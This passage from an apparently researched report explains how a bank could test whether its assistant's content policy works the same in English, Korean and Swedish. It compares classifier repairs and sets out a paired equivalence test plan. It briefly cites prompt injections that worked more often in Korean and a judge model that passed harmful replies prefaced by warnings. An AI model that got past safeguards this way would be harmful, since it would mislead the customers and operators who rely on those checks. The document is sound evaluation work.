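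The same job can cover different subjects in different countries. Many Korean tenants rent under a system called *jeonse*, in which they pay the landlord a large deposit instead of monthly rent, often with a bank loan, so a question about a rental contract may be a banking question. Swedish banks issue BankID, an electronic identity that people also use to log in to public services. A customer who can't log in to the tax agency's website may have good reason to ask the bank. An assistant that applied "discuss only banking" literally might turn both customers away.

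Greetings and personal remarks are harder to classify. A customer might ask how the assistant is, explain that she missed a payment because her mother died, or write "God willing, I'll pay on Friday". None of these remarks is about banking by itself, but a human employee would be unlikely to refuse to respond. A filter that checked each sentence separately could block an ordinary conversation. If it allowed every personal remark, though, the assistant might start giving advice about grief or religion.

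People in different countries may expect different amounts of small talk from a bank, but the studies above don't test this. Raters judged whether posts were hateful or offensive and whether replies were safe or polite, not whether a message belonged in a service conversation. The topic test by Lei and colleagues used exam questions on unrelated subjects, which few people would consider small talk. UbuntuGuard includes questions about religion, but as the subject of the conversation rather than a passing remark. To find out, the bank would have to ask its Korean and Swedish staff to label real customer messages, preferably with several people labelling each message, since colleagues may also disagree.

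### One global rule or local rules

A single global rule treats customers alike and is easier to check. It can also protect minorities from the opinions of a local majority, since a majority vote by country hides the views of smaller groups. For example, if the bank used the verdict of Lee and colleagues' Singaporean raters as its local rule, it would allow the post about Malays, who are a minority in Singapore.

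But a global rule may reflect some countries' views more than others'. Lee and colleagues found that language models matched hate speech judgments from Australia, Britain and the United States better than those from Singapore and South Africa. The models also struggled when asked to judge on behalf of a particular country. If an English rule leaves the model to interpret words like "offensive", the model may therefore apply the standards of some English-speaking countries.

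Local rules can follow local law, but some laws restrict political speech. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, one of BabelSafe's sources, require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A company that copied every local rule into its policy would help censor its users. Local rules also go out of date. BabelSafe's English rules draw partly on a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

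A company can sometimes have its model warn users about a law instead of ignoring the law or refusing to help. Choi and colleagues' scenarios include laws against blasphemy and insulting a monarch, and a model passes if it points out the risk. A warning informs users and leaves the decision to them, without the company enforcing the law on the government's behalf, as it would by refusing. Warnings work less well when the company itself would break the law, as with the Swedish beer advertisement.

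For insults and other matters of taste, the rating studies support a shared, precisely defined rule, because a separate rule for each country would still be wrong for many people there. Local exceptions make more sense when they are based on a law or a product, such as *jeonse* loans in Korea or BankID in Sweden. The bank can check these against a legal text or its own list of services, but it could not check a claim about what Koreans or Swedes find rude that way.

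## Which repairs have been shown to work?

Training a safety classifier in several languages has the strongest evidence. In one comparison, it raised the average F1 by 17 points, even though the extra examples were mostly translations from English. Translating each message into English before classifying it also helps in many languages, but it adds a delay and can remove the words that break a rule. Some other commonly recommended repairs are supported only by advice or developers' impressions. No published study appears to have tested any of these repairs on a rule like the bank's with Korean or Swedish customers.

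| Repair | What it could fix | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate messages into English, then classify | Missed violations | Experiments, mixed results | An extra step for every message |
| Train the classifier on translated examples | Missed violations | Experiments, large gains | Making the data and retraining |
| Train on a few languages to cover many | Missed violations | Experiments, mostly on translated tests | The same, with less data |
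| Train the model on translated system prompts | Ignored or misread rules | Developers' own impression | Only the model's developer can do it |
| Set a threshold for each language | Uneven strictness | Experiments, mostly on related tasks | Hundreds of labelled messages per language |
| Add local examples to the policy | Missed slang, unclear terms | One study | Local staff time, some false alarms |
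| Offer only tested languages | Failures nobody has checked for | Advice | Less service for other customers |

None of these repairs helps when a rule doesn't fit local law or products, as when the bank's assistant turns away a Swedish saver asking about an *investeringssparkonto*. The bank needs a locally written rule for such cases.

### Translating the message first

Classifiers usually work best in English, so the bank's software could translate a Korean message into English and classify the translation. The assistant would still read the original and answer in Korean. In *X-Guard*, one component identifies the language, a second translates the text into English, and a third labels the translation as safe or unsafe.

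X-Guard's developers tested it on 500 English texts that they had machine-translated into 132 languages. Accuracy was 97.2% in English but averaged 70.4% across the other languages. It missed 35% of the unsafe texts in those languages and flagged 23% of the safe ones, compared with 4% and 1% in English. The texts and the classifier were the same throughout, so the drop must come almost entirely from the translation, either into the other language or back into English.

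This table compares its accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3, which classifies the original text.

| Language | X-Guard (translates first) | Llama Guard 3 (original text) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 83 | 79 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 |
| Thai | 81 | 75 |
| Portuguese | 82 | 80 |
| Italian | 73 | 80 |
| Spanish | 71 | 81 |
| French | 70 | 87 |

X-Guard did worst in French and Spanish, which both have plenty of text available, so translation quality doesn't depend only on the amount of text. Initial language support doesn't fully explain the results either, because X-Guard's translation model supported French from the start, along with Korean and Swedish.

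The two systems use different classifiers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of translating. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta and two universities, comes closer. It used online comments in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people. Translating first did better than the best classifier run on the original text in 13 of 16 languages when that classifier hadn't trained on similar data, but in only 3 of 7 when it had. The researchers picked the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, which favours translation because there were more combinations than classifiers to choose from. But translating still did better in 12 of 16 languages when they used the same classifier for both methods.

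The classifiers in that study were small toxicity detectors, and the languages didn't include Korean or Swedish. So the study doesn't show that translating would beat PolyGuard or Qwen3Guard, which lose only a few points in Korean.

Translating requests into English can also help newer models. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, on identifying what a user wanted by choosing one answer from a fixed list. This task is closer to the bank's topic rule than detecting insults is. One test used requests that native speakers had written in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Translating these into English raised the share of correct answers from 84 to 89% for one model, from 81 to 91% for another and from 70 to 92% for the third. Because the requests weren't originally in English,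 the gain can't come from the translator restoring an original English wording.

### What translation loses

A literal translator could turn a question about *multagi* into one about adding water to Samsung shares, which a classifier wouldn't recognise as a request for investment advice. Translation can also remove tone. English has no equivalent of the Korean verb endings that mark politeness, so a classifier given only the translation couldn't check whether the assistant had spoken politely.

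*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that errors are especially likely with dialects and mixed languages, and that translation can add offensive content as well as hide it. But X-Guard handled many mixed-language prompts correctly when its developers tested it on 100 that hid questions in one language between questions in others. It translated the pieces separately and judged 83 of the prompts correctly, against 62 for Llama Guard 3.

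Some language models also refuse to translate toxic text, which leaves the toxicity classifier without a usable translation. In *Translate, then Detect*, further training on translation made Llama 3.1 8B refuse less often in every language, but it tended to make toxicity detection worse in low-resource languages. Dedicated translation software may avoid these refusals.

The check can't start until the translation is finished, and to check the assistant's replies, the bank would have to translate them too. *Translate, then Detect* didn't measure the delay. The bank could hide some of it by letting the assistant draft an answer in the meantime and holding it back until the check was complete.

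### Training on translated examples

The developer of a classifier can instead translate the training examples once, which adds no delay when customers use the system. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) adapted an English safety dataset from Nvidia into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai, producing 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English.

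Before translating, the researchers tried to adapt the English examples to each target culture. A language model marked about a quarter of the examples as tied to a particular place or group, and another model rewrote these for each culture, still in English. A question about getting a fake US Social Security card could become, for example, one about a fake Aadhaar card, an Indian identity document. Four models then voted on whether the new version was harmful, and the researchers kept it only if the verdict matched the original label.

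The researchers then translated everything with Google Translate. As a final check, they translated the examples back into English and dropped those whose safety label had changed.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over eight tests. All four classifiers are built on the same type of Llama model.

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's earlier classifier, English only | 64.2 |
| Translated examples, no cultural adaptation | 81.7 |
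| Translated and culturally adapted examples | 82.8 |
| The same, with added attack examples and stricter filtering | 84.2 |

Most of the gain came from simply having examples in other languages. On requests from the researchers' own test, the Japanese F1 score rose from 50 to 85 with plain translation, while the English score stayed at about 86.

The cultural adaptation added only about one point, and some of that gain may have other causes. On PolyGuard's translated requests, for example, the English score also rose by almost four points, although nobody had adapted the English examples to another culture. The extra variety in the training data may have helped, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

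The method is also unlikely to teach a classifier local slang. The rewriting happens in English, so a term like *multagi* would appear only if the translation software produced it. Joshi and colleagues note that some of the rewriting was superficial and that the fixed list of harms may miss culture-specific ones.

They also trained versions on 2 to 12 languages and tested each version on 17. The average F1 for requests was 79.1 with two training languages and 84.3 with four. Going from four to nine added less than a point. The nine-language version averaged 85.0 on all 17, about the same as on its nine training languages, so its average on the other eight must have been almost as high.

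Korean was among those eight, and Swedish was among the untrained languages in a second test with a similar result. The published results are only averages, so either language could lag behind. Adding Korean and two other languages to the nine used in training raised the 17-language average by 0.4 points, but a gain of almost seven points in Korean alone would have raised it by the same amount.

### Grouping languages to cover a hundred

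In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) chose their training languages more systematically. They translated the MultiJail requests into 100 languages and fed them to XLM-R, a language model trained on those languages. For each language, they averaged the model's internal numbers over all the sentences to get one list of numbers. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the languages into eight groups with similar lists.

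The researchers trained a classifier on 13 languages, choosing one or two well-resourced languages from each group. Swedish is grouped with English and German, and Korean with Chinese and Vietnamese, all four of which were training languages. The researchers give no separate score for Swedish or Korean, so the closest evidence comes from other languages in the same groups that the classifier wasn't trained on.

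| Language | Relevance | Average of six tests | Aegis test | JBB-Behaviors test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Trained | 86.3 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Afrikaans | Untrained, in Swedish's group | 84.0 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Icelandic | Untrained, in Swedish's group | 82.6 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Thai | Untrained, in Korean's group | 84.7 | 79.8 | 68.6 |

The classifier's average score falls by at most four points in these languages, but four of the six tests contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. On the two tests that also include harmless requests, Aegis and JBB-Behaviors, the losses are between 3 and 10 points. About half of the JBB-Behaviors requests are harmless, and the Thai score on that test is barely above the 67 or so that a filter would get by flagging everything.

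Grouping made some difference. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.3 on the languages in Hindi's group, and one trained only on Chinese scored 82.7. The Chinese version led by less than a point in Chinese's group. Bansal and Mishra didn't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen another way, so it is unclear how much the grouping helped beyond training on varied languages.

The classifier is small, and the researchers report that it runs more than ten times as fast as large ones. But nearly all of its non-English tests are machine translations. On a collection of questions about local cultures, its F1 was 56.8. Every question was harmful, so this score means it caught only about 40% of them.

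### Training models on translated system prompts

Developers could also train a model to obey system prompts in several languages. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for a family of open models. Few public training conversations include a system prompt, so the team wrote some. For example, if the assistant gave its name in a conversation, they added a system prompt containing that name. They added general prompts to other conversations to teach the model not to mention its instructions when they were irrelevant. People then translated the prompts into the other training languages.

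The team reports that the model follows system prompts in several languages, whatever language the user writes in, and doesn't slip back into the language of the prompt. If so, this would address two of the problems found in other models. But the report's benchmarks cover skills such as translation, mathematics and reading comprehension, and don't test whether the model follows system prompts. Many of the prompts also concerned the assistant's identity, and a model could learn to give the right name in Spanish without learning to refuse to give investment advice.

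### A separate threshold for each language

Many classifiers give a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the software acts. The same threshold can be stricter in one language than in another. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a model correctly recognised a request for the time in three languages but gave its answer a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would act on the English answer and send the other two to a person.

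One test used 1,000 requests in 51 languages, including Korean and Swedish. Even when a model was right in both English and another language, its English answer passed the threshold more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. Translating the requests into English cut that gap to about one point. Translating the question and the answer options into the user's language didn't help, and for one model it widened the gap.

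Setting a threshold for each language takes more data than one might expect. Yao and colleagues used 83 labelled requests per language to set thresholds that kept errors within 5%. On new requests, errors exceeded that limit in 17 of the 51 languages. The researchers then looked for thresholds that would keep errors within the limit with 90% confidence. With 300 labelled requests per language, they found one in 63% of trials for one model, 55% for another and 11% for the third.

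Other studies also warn against reusing an English threshold. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set one on 1,000 English requests and found that the promised accuracy didn't carry over to other languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), whose tests include harmful and toxic text, recommends checking each language before launch.

Adjusting the threshold can't help if the classifier doesn't recognise the violation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.64 for a multilingual toxicity classifier tested on implied hate. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier missed 19 to 54% of the hateful messages and wrongly flagged 39 to 62% of the harmless ones, depending on the language. Moving the threshold would mostly have exchanged one kind of error for the other. The bank may not have a threshold to adjust, because classifiers that read a written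 policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, normally give a verdict rather than a score.

### Local examples and tested languages

Adding local examples to the policy requires no retraining. The evidence comes mainly from Park and colleagues, whose Korean additions to an English policy improved their classifier but also caused a few false alarms. The list of examples would need new terms as slang changed, and it might not help with terms nobody had listed.

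Finally, the bank could offer the assistant only in languages it has tested. This is a precaution, and no experiment here measures its effect. A practical reason for it is that developers may not guarantee performance in every language their model includes. The Salamandra team focused their instruction training on Catalan, Spanish and English, and don't guarantee performance in the other languages, partly because they couldn't test them thoroughly. They had also tried training on every language they had data for, but stopped because results in their main languages got worse.

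To enforce such a limit or apply separate thresholds, the bank's software would have to identify the language of each message. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) points out that language identification is weaker for low-resource languages. Very short messages are also hard to identify, since a customer who types only "ETF?" could be writing in Korean, Swedish or English. If the bank sent every message in an unsupported or unclear language to its staff, a customer writing in Ewe would avoid an untested filter but might wait much longer for an answer.

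## How can a policy be shown to work the same way in two languages?

Before the bank can call Korean or Swedish a tested language, it has to show that its policy leads to the same decisions on matched cases in that language and in English, within a stated margin. Similar average scores aren't enough, because decisions on individual cases could still differ. The bank first has to check that the policy text means the same thing in both languages and that each test case keeps its correct verdict. It can then run the matched cases, compare the decisions pair by pair, and check that its grader is equally reliable in both languages. With a margin of five percentage points, this usually takes several hundred cases per language. No published study appears to have done all of this for a rule like the bank's in Korean or Swedish.

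### Checking the policy text

If the bank translates its policy into Korean instead of keeping it in English, a common way to check the translation is back-translation. One translator puts the English text into Korean, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates the Korean back into English. Someone then compares the two English texts. This lets a head office where nobody reads Korean spot a missing "not" or a dropped condition. But *joeon*, a friendly tip, and *jamun*, professional consultation, can both come back as "advice", so the English texts would match whichever word the first translator had chosen.

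Survey researchers have the same problem with questionnaires, because answers can't be compared if a question's meaning changes between countries. The European Social Survey relies mainly on team review. Two translators work independently and discuss their versions with a reviewer, and an adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements. The team then tests the questionnaire on a small group and documents its decisions.

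The bank could test its policy in a similar way by giving the same 30 borderline replies to Korean staff with the Korean policy and to bilingual colleagues with the English one. If the two groups disagreed about "I'd hold on to them if I were you", the bank would discover the problem with *jamun* that back-translation had missed. The reviewers need to know banking rules as well as Korean. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises combining native speakers with subject experts when testing for dangerous uses.

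A faster method is automatic scoring, in which a language model compares each translation with the original and lowers the score for errors. Abdullahi and colleagues scored UbuntuGuard's translated policies this way, and the averages were 95% in Ewe, 43% in Igbo and zero in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi that they then left out. They kept a policy and its conversation only if both scored above 70%. All 345 Ewe pairs in the test set passed, but only 98 of 388 Igbo pairs did.

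To choose the cut-off, the researchers had one native speaker of each of four languages review 20 pairs. They concluded that translations scoring above 70% preserved the policy's intent, and applied the same cut-off to the other languages. They acknowledge that a score may mean different things in different languages. The Ewe result is especially uncertain, because a scoring model with poor Ewe may miss errors.

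Dropping bad translations also changes the test. If simple policies are translated well more often than complicated ones, the remaining Igbo cases will be easier than the full English set. The bank can avoid both problems because it has only one policy, which people can read in full. Automatic scores are more useful for finding bad translations among thousands of test messages.

### Checking that test cases keep their labels

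Each test case needs a label, meaning the correct verdict under the policy. Translation can change that verdict, as translating *multagi* literally would.

Kumar and colleagues checked this for PolyGuard's data. For each of 16 languages, they took 50 items, balanced between harmful and harmless. Three bilingual raters labelled both the English original and the translation of each item. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

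α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If half the items are harmful, two people who label at random will disagree about half the time. An alpha of 0.46 therefore means two raters disagreed on about 27% of items, and an alpha of 0.94 means they disagreed on about 3%.

Kumar and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 between individual raters, although their figures for the separate languages average only 0.41. When they compared the majority label for each original with the majority label for its translation, the average alpha was 0.94.

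| Agreement (alpha) | Korean | Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, on the English originals | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Between raters, on the translations | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Between the majority labels of original and translation | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With 50 balanced items, 0.96 corresponds to one changed label and 1.00 to none, so translation rarely changed the verdict in Korean or Swedish. Japanese had the lowest figure, 0.76, which corresponds to about six changed labels. The raters often disagreed with one another, but at nearly the same rate on the originals and the translations. Many labels were therefore uncertain before translation, and translation wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

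The 0.94 probably overstates how well labels survive translation, because the same three people judged both versions and could repeat their first answers. Raters who each independently picked the correct label 84% of the time would produce the 27% disagreement. Two separate panels of three such raters would reach different majority verdicts on about 13% of items, even if both read the same English text. The bank could run a stricter check by having different people label each version, but it would need to compare the result with that 13% baseline.

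The bank's reviewers should also label each case separately before they discuss it, so that their disagreements are recorded. For *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026), three native Korean speakers checked whether 60 of 624 Korean prompts sounded natural and preserved the original intent. They rated the prompts jointly and produced a single set of scores, so nobody can tell how often they disagreed.

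Even a perfect translation needs a new label when the law or the product differs, as with the Swedish *investeringssparkonto* (investment savings account). The bank should remove such cases from the matched set and test them separately.

### Translated, adapted and native test cases

The bank can translate its English test cases, adapt them to local conditions, or ask local people to write new ones. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. They classified 8 as written entirely by native speakers, 2 as fully translated from English, 2 as fully synthetic and 25 as mixtures. These counts are approximate, since a second author who rescored 12 of the benchmarks agreed only weakly with the first on how native the data was (kappa 0.21).

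Translation is cheap but can introduce many errors. LinguaSafe, one benchmark in the review, initially had errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. After language models reworked the text and people refined it, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. The scenarios still came mostly from English, so better translation couldn't add harms missing from the English set.

Test prompts written directly in the language being tested can reveal more failures. IndoSafety found that models gave unsafe replies much more often in colloquial Indonesian and regional languages than in formal Indonesian. FLAMES, a Chinese test built partly around Chinese values, drew unsafe replies from ChatGPT in 53% of cases, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese tests. But FLAMES also used more elaborate attacks, so its cultural content may explain only part of the difference.

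Native test sets can overrepresent one country and can be difficult and expensive to build. About two thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark, came from Egypt. AfriHate, which covers 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions to build. The professionals who adapted RTP-LX's prompts into 28 languages earned $19 to $54 an hour.

The bigger difficulty in comparing two languages is that native cases usually have no English counterpart. If an assistant fails 15% of native Korean cases and 10% of native English ones, the Korean cases may simply be harder.

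| Test cases | Can the bank compare them in pairs? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | Yes | Misses local slang and may contain translation errors |
| Adapted, with local products and names | Usually | The changes may make a case easier or harder |
| Written afresh from a shared scenario | Yes | Takes more work than translation |
| Written natively, without a shared scenario | No | Hard to compare with English |

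Writing from a shared scenario suits the bank best. Given the scenario "a customer whose shares have fallen asks whether to buy more", an English writer and a Korean writer each phrase the question as a customer would, and the Korean writer can use *multagi*. Han and colleagues used this approach for their Korean business assistant. The bank would still need a separate native set for questions with no English equivalent.

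The Frontier Model Forum also advises against relying only on machine-translated tests, partly because a model may have been trained on the English originals of a public test. The model could then do unusually well on the English cases, which would exaggerate the gap with Korean, or it could do better in both languages than it would with real customers. The bank can avoid this by writing its own cases and keeping them private.

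### Comparing decisions pair by pair

Suppose the bank runs 200 matched cases, and the assistant makes 20 mistakes in English (10%) and 30 in Korean (15%). If the bank treats these as two separate groups, chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.13). Comparing the English and Korean results for each matched case provides stronger evidence.

| | Korean right | Korean wrong |
|---|---|---|
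| English right | 167 | 13 |
| English wrong | 3 | 17 |

The assistant did equally well in both languages in 184 cases. In the other 16, it failed only in Korean 13 times and only in English 3 times. If language made no difference, each of these 16 cases would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of cases that failed only in the first language, and c is the number that failed only in the second. The result is 10² / 16 = 6.25, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The paired test therefore detects a difference that comparing the two averages couldn't establish. Hard cases tend to be hard in both languages, and pairing removes that shared variation.

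In the joint government test by Vij and colleagues, 98 prompt injections worked only in Korean and 29 worked only in English. McNemar's statistic for this split is 69² / 127, or about 37.5. If language made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in a billion tests.

That probability is too extreme, because the counts seem to pool two models, so the same attack can appear twice. The test assumes that every pair is independent. In the worst case, both models would have reacted identically to every attack, leaving only half as many independent pairs. The statistic would then be about 18.7, still far above 3.84.

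To use this test, the bank has to record which English case belongs to which Korean one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand work over to tools, had results for 5,000 individual cases but hadn't linked them across conditions. It therefore couldn't use McNemar's test and had to compare the averages of three runs instead.

McNemar's test can also miss differences in how a policy works in two languages. If 60 cases failed only in Korean and 60 only in English, the statistic would be zero, even though the assistant had made different decisions in 120 matched pairs. The bank should report the share of pairs with different decisions as well. It can estimate how much of that share is random by running the English cases twice and counting how many decisions change.

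### Why finding no difference doesn't prove equivalence

Suppose the assistant makes 20 mistakes in 200 English cases and 24 in 200 Korean ones. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the true Korean error rate could still be 7 points higher than the English rate. With few enough cases, a bank could fail to find a difference between almost any two systems.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The bank chooses the largest difference it would accept, called the margin, and starts by assuming that the real difference is at least that large. It then needs evidence that neither language's result exceeds the other's by the margin or more. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this method, known as two one-sided tests. The bank can apply it by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that the whole interval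 lies within the margin, as *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does.

With 20 mistakes in 200 English cases and 24 in 200 Korean cases, the interval for the difference in error rates runs from 3 points better in Korean to 7 points worse, so the assistant fails a test with a 5-point margin. With 62 and 74 mistakes in 617 cases each, the error rates are almost the same as before, but the interval runs from 1 point better to 4.9 points worse, so the assistant narrowly passes.

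The bank can work out the number of cases in advance. Suppose the assistant breaks the rule in 10% of cases in both languages, and the margin is 5 points. The bank accepts a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and wants an 80% chance of passing if the languages really are equal. The number of cases per language is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05² ≈ 617

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failing by bad luck, split equally between the two directions. The next part measures how much the error rates vary by chance. Because the margin is squared, halving the margin would require four times as many cases.

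This formula treats the English and Korean cases as unrelated. With matched pairs, the bank can replace 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 with the share of pairs that fail in only one language. The table compares the two approaches, assuming this share is 6%.

| Margin | Unrelated cases, per language | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 52 |
| 5 points | 617 | 206 |
| 3 points | 1,713 | 571 |

The figure of 52 is too optimistic, because only about three pairs would differ and the formula is unreliable with so few. All the figures assume that the error rate is exactly the same in both languages. If Korean customers faced an error rate of 12% instead of 10%, the bank would need about 1,344 unrelated cases per language for the same chance of passing with a 5-point margin.

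Choosing the margin takes judgement, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* allowed 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically differ by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allowed 5 points because the gap between its best group of models and the next was 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. The bank should base its margin on the harm a mistake would cause and set it before anyone sees the results.

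A difference between two languages can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin for treating them as equivalent. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles in English and Korean. Across 12 models, scores ranged from 2.7 points better in Korean to 5 points worse, and the tests supported equivalence within a preset margin of 10 points. On the puzzles that could be paired across languages, McNemar's test found significant differences for four models, of up to 4.8 points. The researchers did not correct for running several tests, so some of these results may be due to chance.

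A margin of 10 points may suit puzzles, but for the bank it could mean accepting almost twice as many violations in Korean as in English. Choi and colleagues also warn that translations still need checking even when results pass the equivalence test. They wrote fixed templates in both languages, then checked that each pair matched in meaning, answer format and scoring rules. A mistranslation that made the Korean puzzles easier could have hidden a real weakness in that language.

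### Checking the grader

Human reviewers or an LLM judge can decide whether each reply broke the rule. The LLM judge is much cheaper, but its reliability varies between languages. In the joint government test, which didn't include Swedish, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of verdicts in six of the ten languages: 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean.

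The judge and the human reviewer disagreed most often over replies that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a legal professional or a testing service. The judge accepted the reply because it contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it. The judge could make the same mistake with a reply such as "I can't give investment advice, but Samsung looks cheap at the moment."

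A disagreement rate doesn't show which way the judge errs. In this invented example, the judge makes no mistakes in English but has one of two weaknesses in Korean.

| | English | Korean, lenient judge | Korean, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that really break the rule | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Share of violations the judge catches | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of good replies it wrongly flags | 0% | 0% | 7% |
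| Violation rate according to the judge | 10% | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Replies on which judge and people disagree | 0% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

The lenient judge hides a real gap of six points, and the strict judge creates a gap of about six points where none exists. Both judges' verdicts differ from people's about as often as the real judge's did in Korean. The bank therefore needs to measure the judge's recall and false positive rate separately in each language.

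Something similar happened with the Korean prompt injections. If the reviewers had added the 19 cases that came from inconsistent grading to the 98 genuine ones, McNemar's statistic would have risen from 37.5 to 53.

Changing the judge can also change the result. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), replacing the main judge raised the measured rate of unsafe replies from 6.4% to 17.4%. The judges seemed to differ on how much practical detail made a reply unsafe. The measured effect of one translation change shifted much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 points. A comparison may therefore hold under a different judge even when the rates change, as long as the judge is equally strict on both sides.

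The two judges agreed on whether a reply was a refusal at least 97.9% of the time, so the researchers made refusal their main measure. The bank would also benefit from a narrow question such as "Does the reply recommend buying, selling or keeping an investment?", which leaves less room for interpretation than "Is the reply appropriate?" But two judges can make the same mistakes. In the joint test, the judge missed many polite refusals in Japanese, so agreement between models can't replace a comparison with people.

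Even a study that checks its judge against people may do little checking in any one language. The item response study by Zhang and colleagues compared its judge's grades with human grades on 300 replies, or 30 per language. Native speakers graded the Chinese, Thai and Bengali replies, while the researchers used Google Translate for other languages, including Korean. Even if the judge had been right about all 30 Korean replies, its real error rate in Korean could have been as high as about 10%.

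The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating LLM judges separately for each language and cultural context. It also advises reporting how often human raters disagree, and breaking results down by language and type of harm instead of giving one total. The Korean reviewers' disagreements in the joint test showed that human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. The reviewers suggested using several grades instead of only "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The bank could add a "borderline" grade and check whether its conclusion changes when borderline replies count as violations.

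### A test plan for Korean and Swedish

The bank could test its assistant with 700 shared scenarios. Half would break the rule, by asking for investment advice or straying from banking, and half would be ordinary banking questions. The bank has to score the two halves separately because the assistant might miss more violations in Korean and turn away more legitimate customers in Swedish. According to Mustafa and Wu, only 5 of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured wrongful refusals or false alarms.

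| Step | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Policy | Two translators and a compliance officer agree on each translation, and local staff try it out on 30 borderline replies |
| Matched cases | Native speakers write each scenario in English, Korean and Swedish, and three people per language label it separately |
| Local cases | Staff in each country write 100 more messages, on subjects such as *jeonse* loans or BankID |
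| Runs | The bank uses the same model and settings throughout, and runs the English cases twice |
| Comparison | It tests Korean and Swedish against English with a 5-point margin, separately for missed violations and wrongful refusals |
| Grader | People read every pair with different verdicts, plus 100 randomly chosen replies per language from the remaining pairs |

The Korean cases should include polite and casual speech, the word *multagi*, and messages that mix in English words such as "ETF". The Swedish cases should include compound words and messages typed without å, ä and ö. The bank can choose a policy language by running the Korean and Swedish messages once with the English policy and once with the translated one.

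The plan involves four comparisons because it covers two languages and two kinds of mistake. If 6% of pairs fail in only one language, 350 pairs give each comparison a 97% chance of passing when the languages are really equal, and the chance that all four pass is roughly 89%. If that share is 10%, those chances fall to 81% and 43%. A pilot with 50 scenarios of each kind would give a rough estimate of the share, and the bank could then add cases if necessary.

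The random sample matters because a lenient judge's mistakes can be among the pairs that seem to agree. In the example above, about 7 of every 100 replies that the lenient Korean judge passed would break the rule. If the reviewers found that many, the bank would have to correct the judge or have people grade all the Korean replies before trusting the comparison.

If an interval extends beyond the margin, the bank hasn't shown that the policy works the same way in both languages, but it may not have shown a difference either. It could run more cases or have its staff handle investment questions in that language in the meantime. If the whole interval lies beyond the margin, more cases are unlikely to help, and the bank needs to repair the system. The local cases have no English counterpart, so the bank should report their results separately and examine each failure individually. It would also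 have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model, because an update could change the assistant's behaviour in one language and not another.
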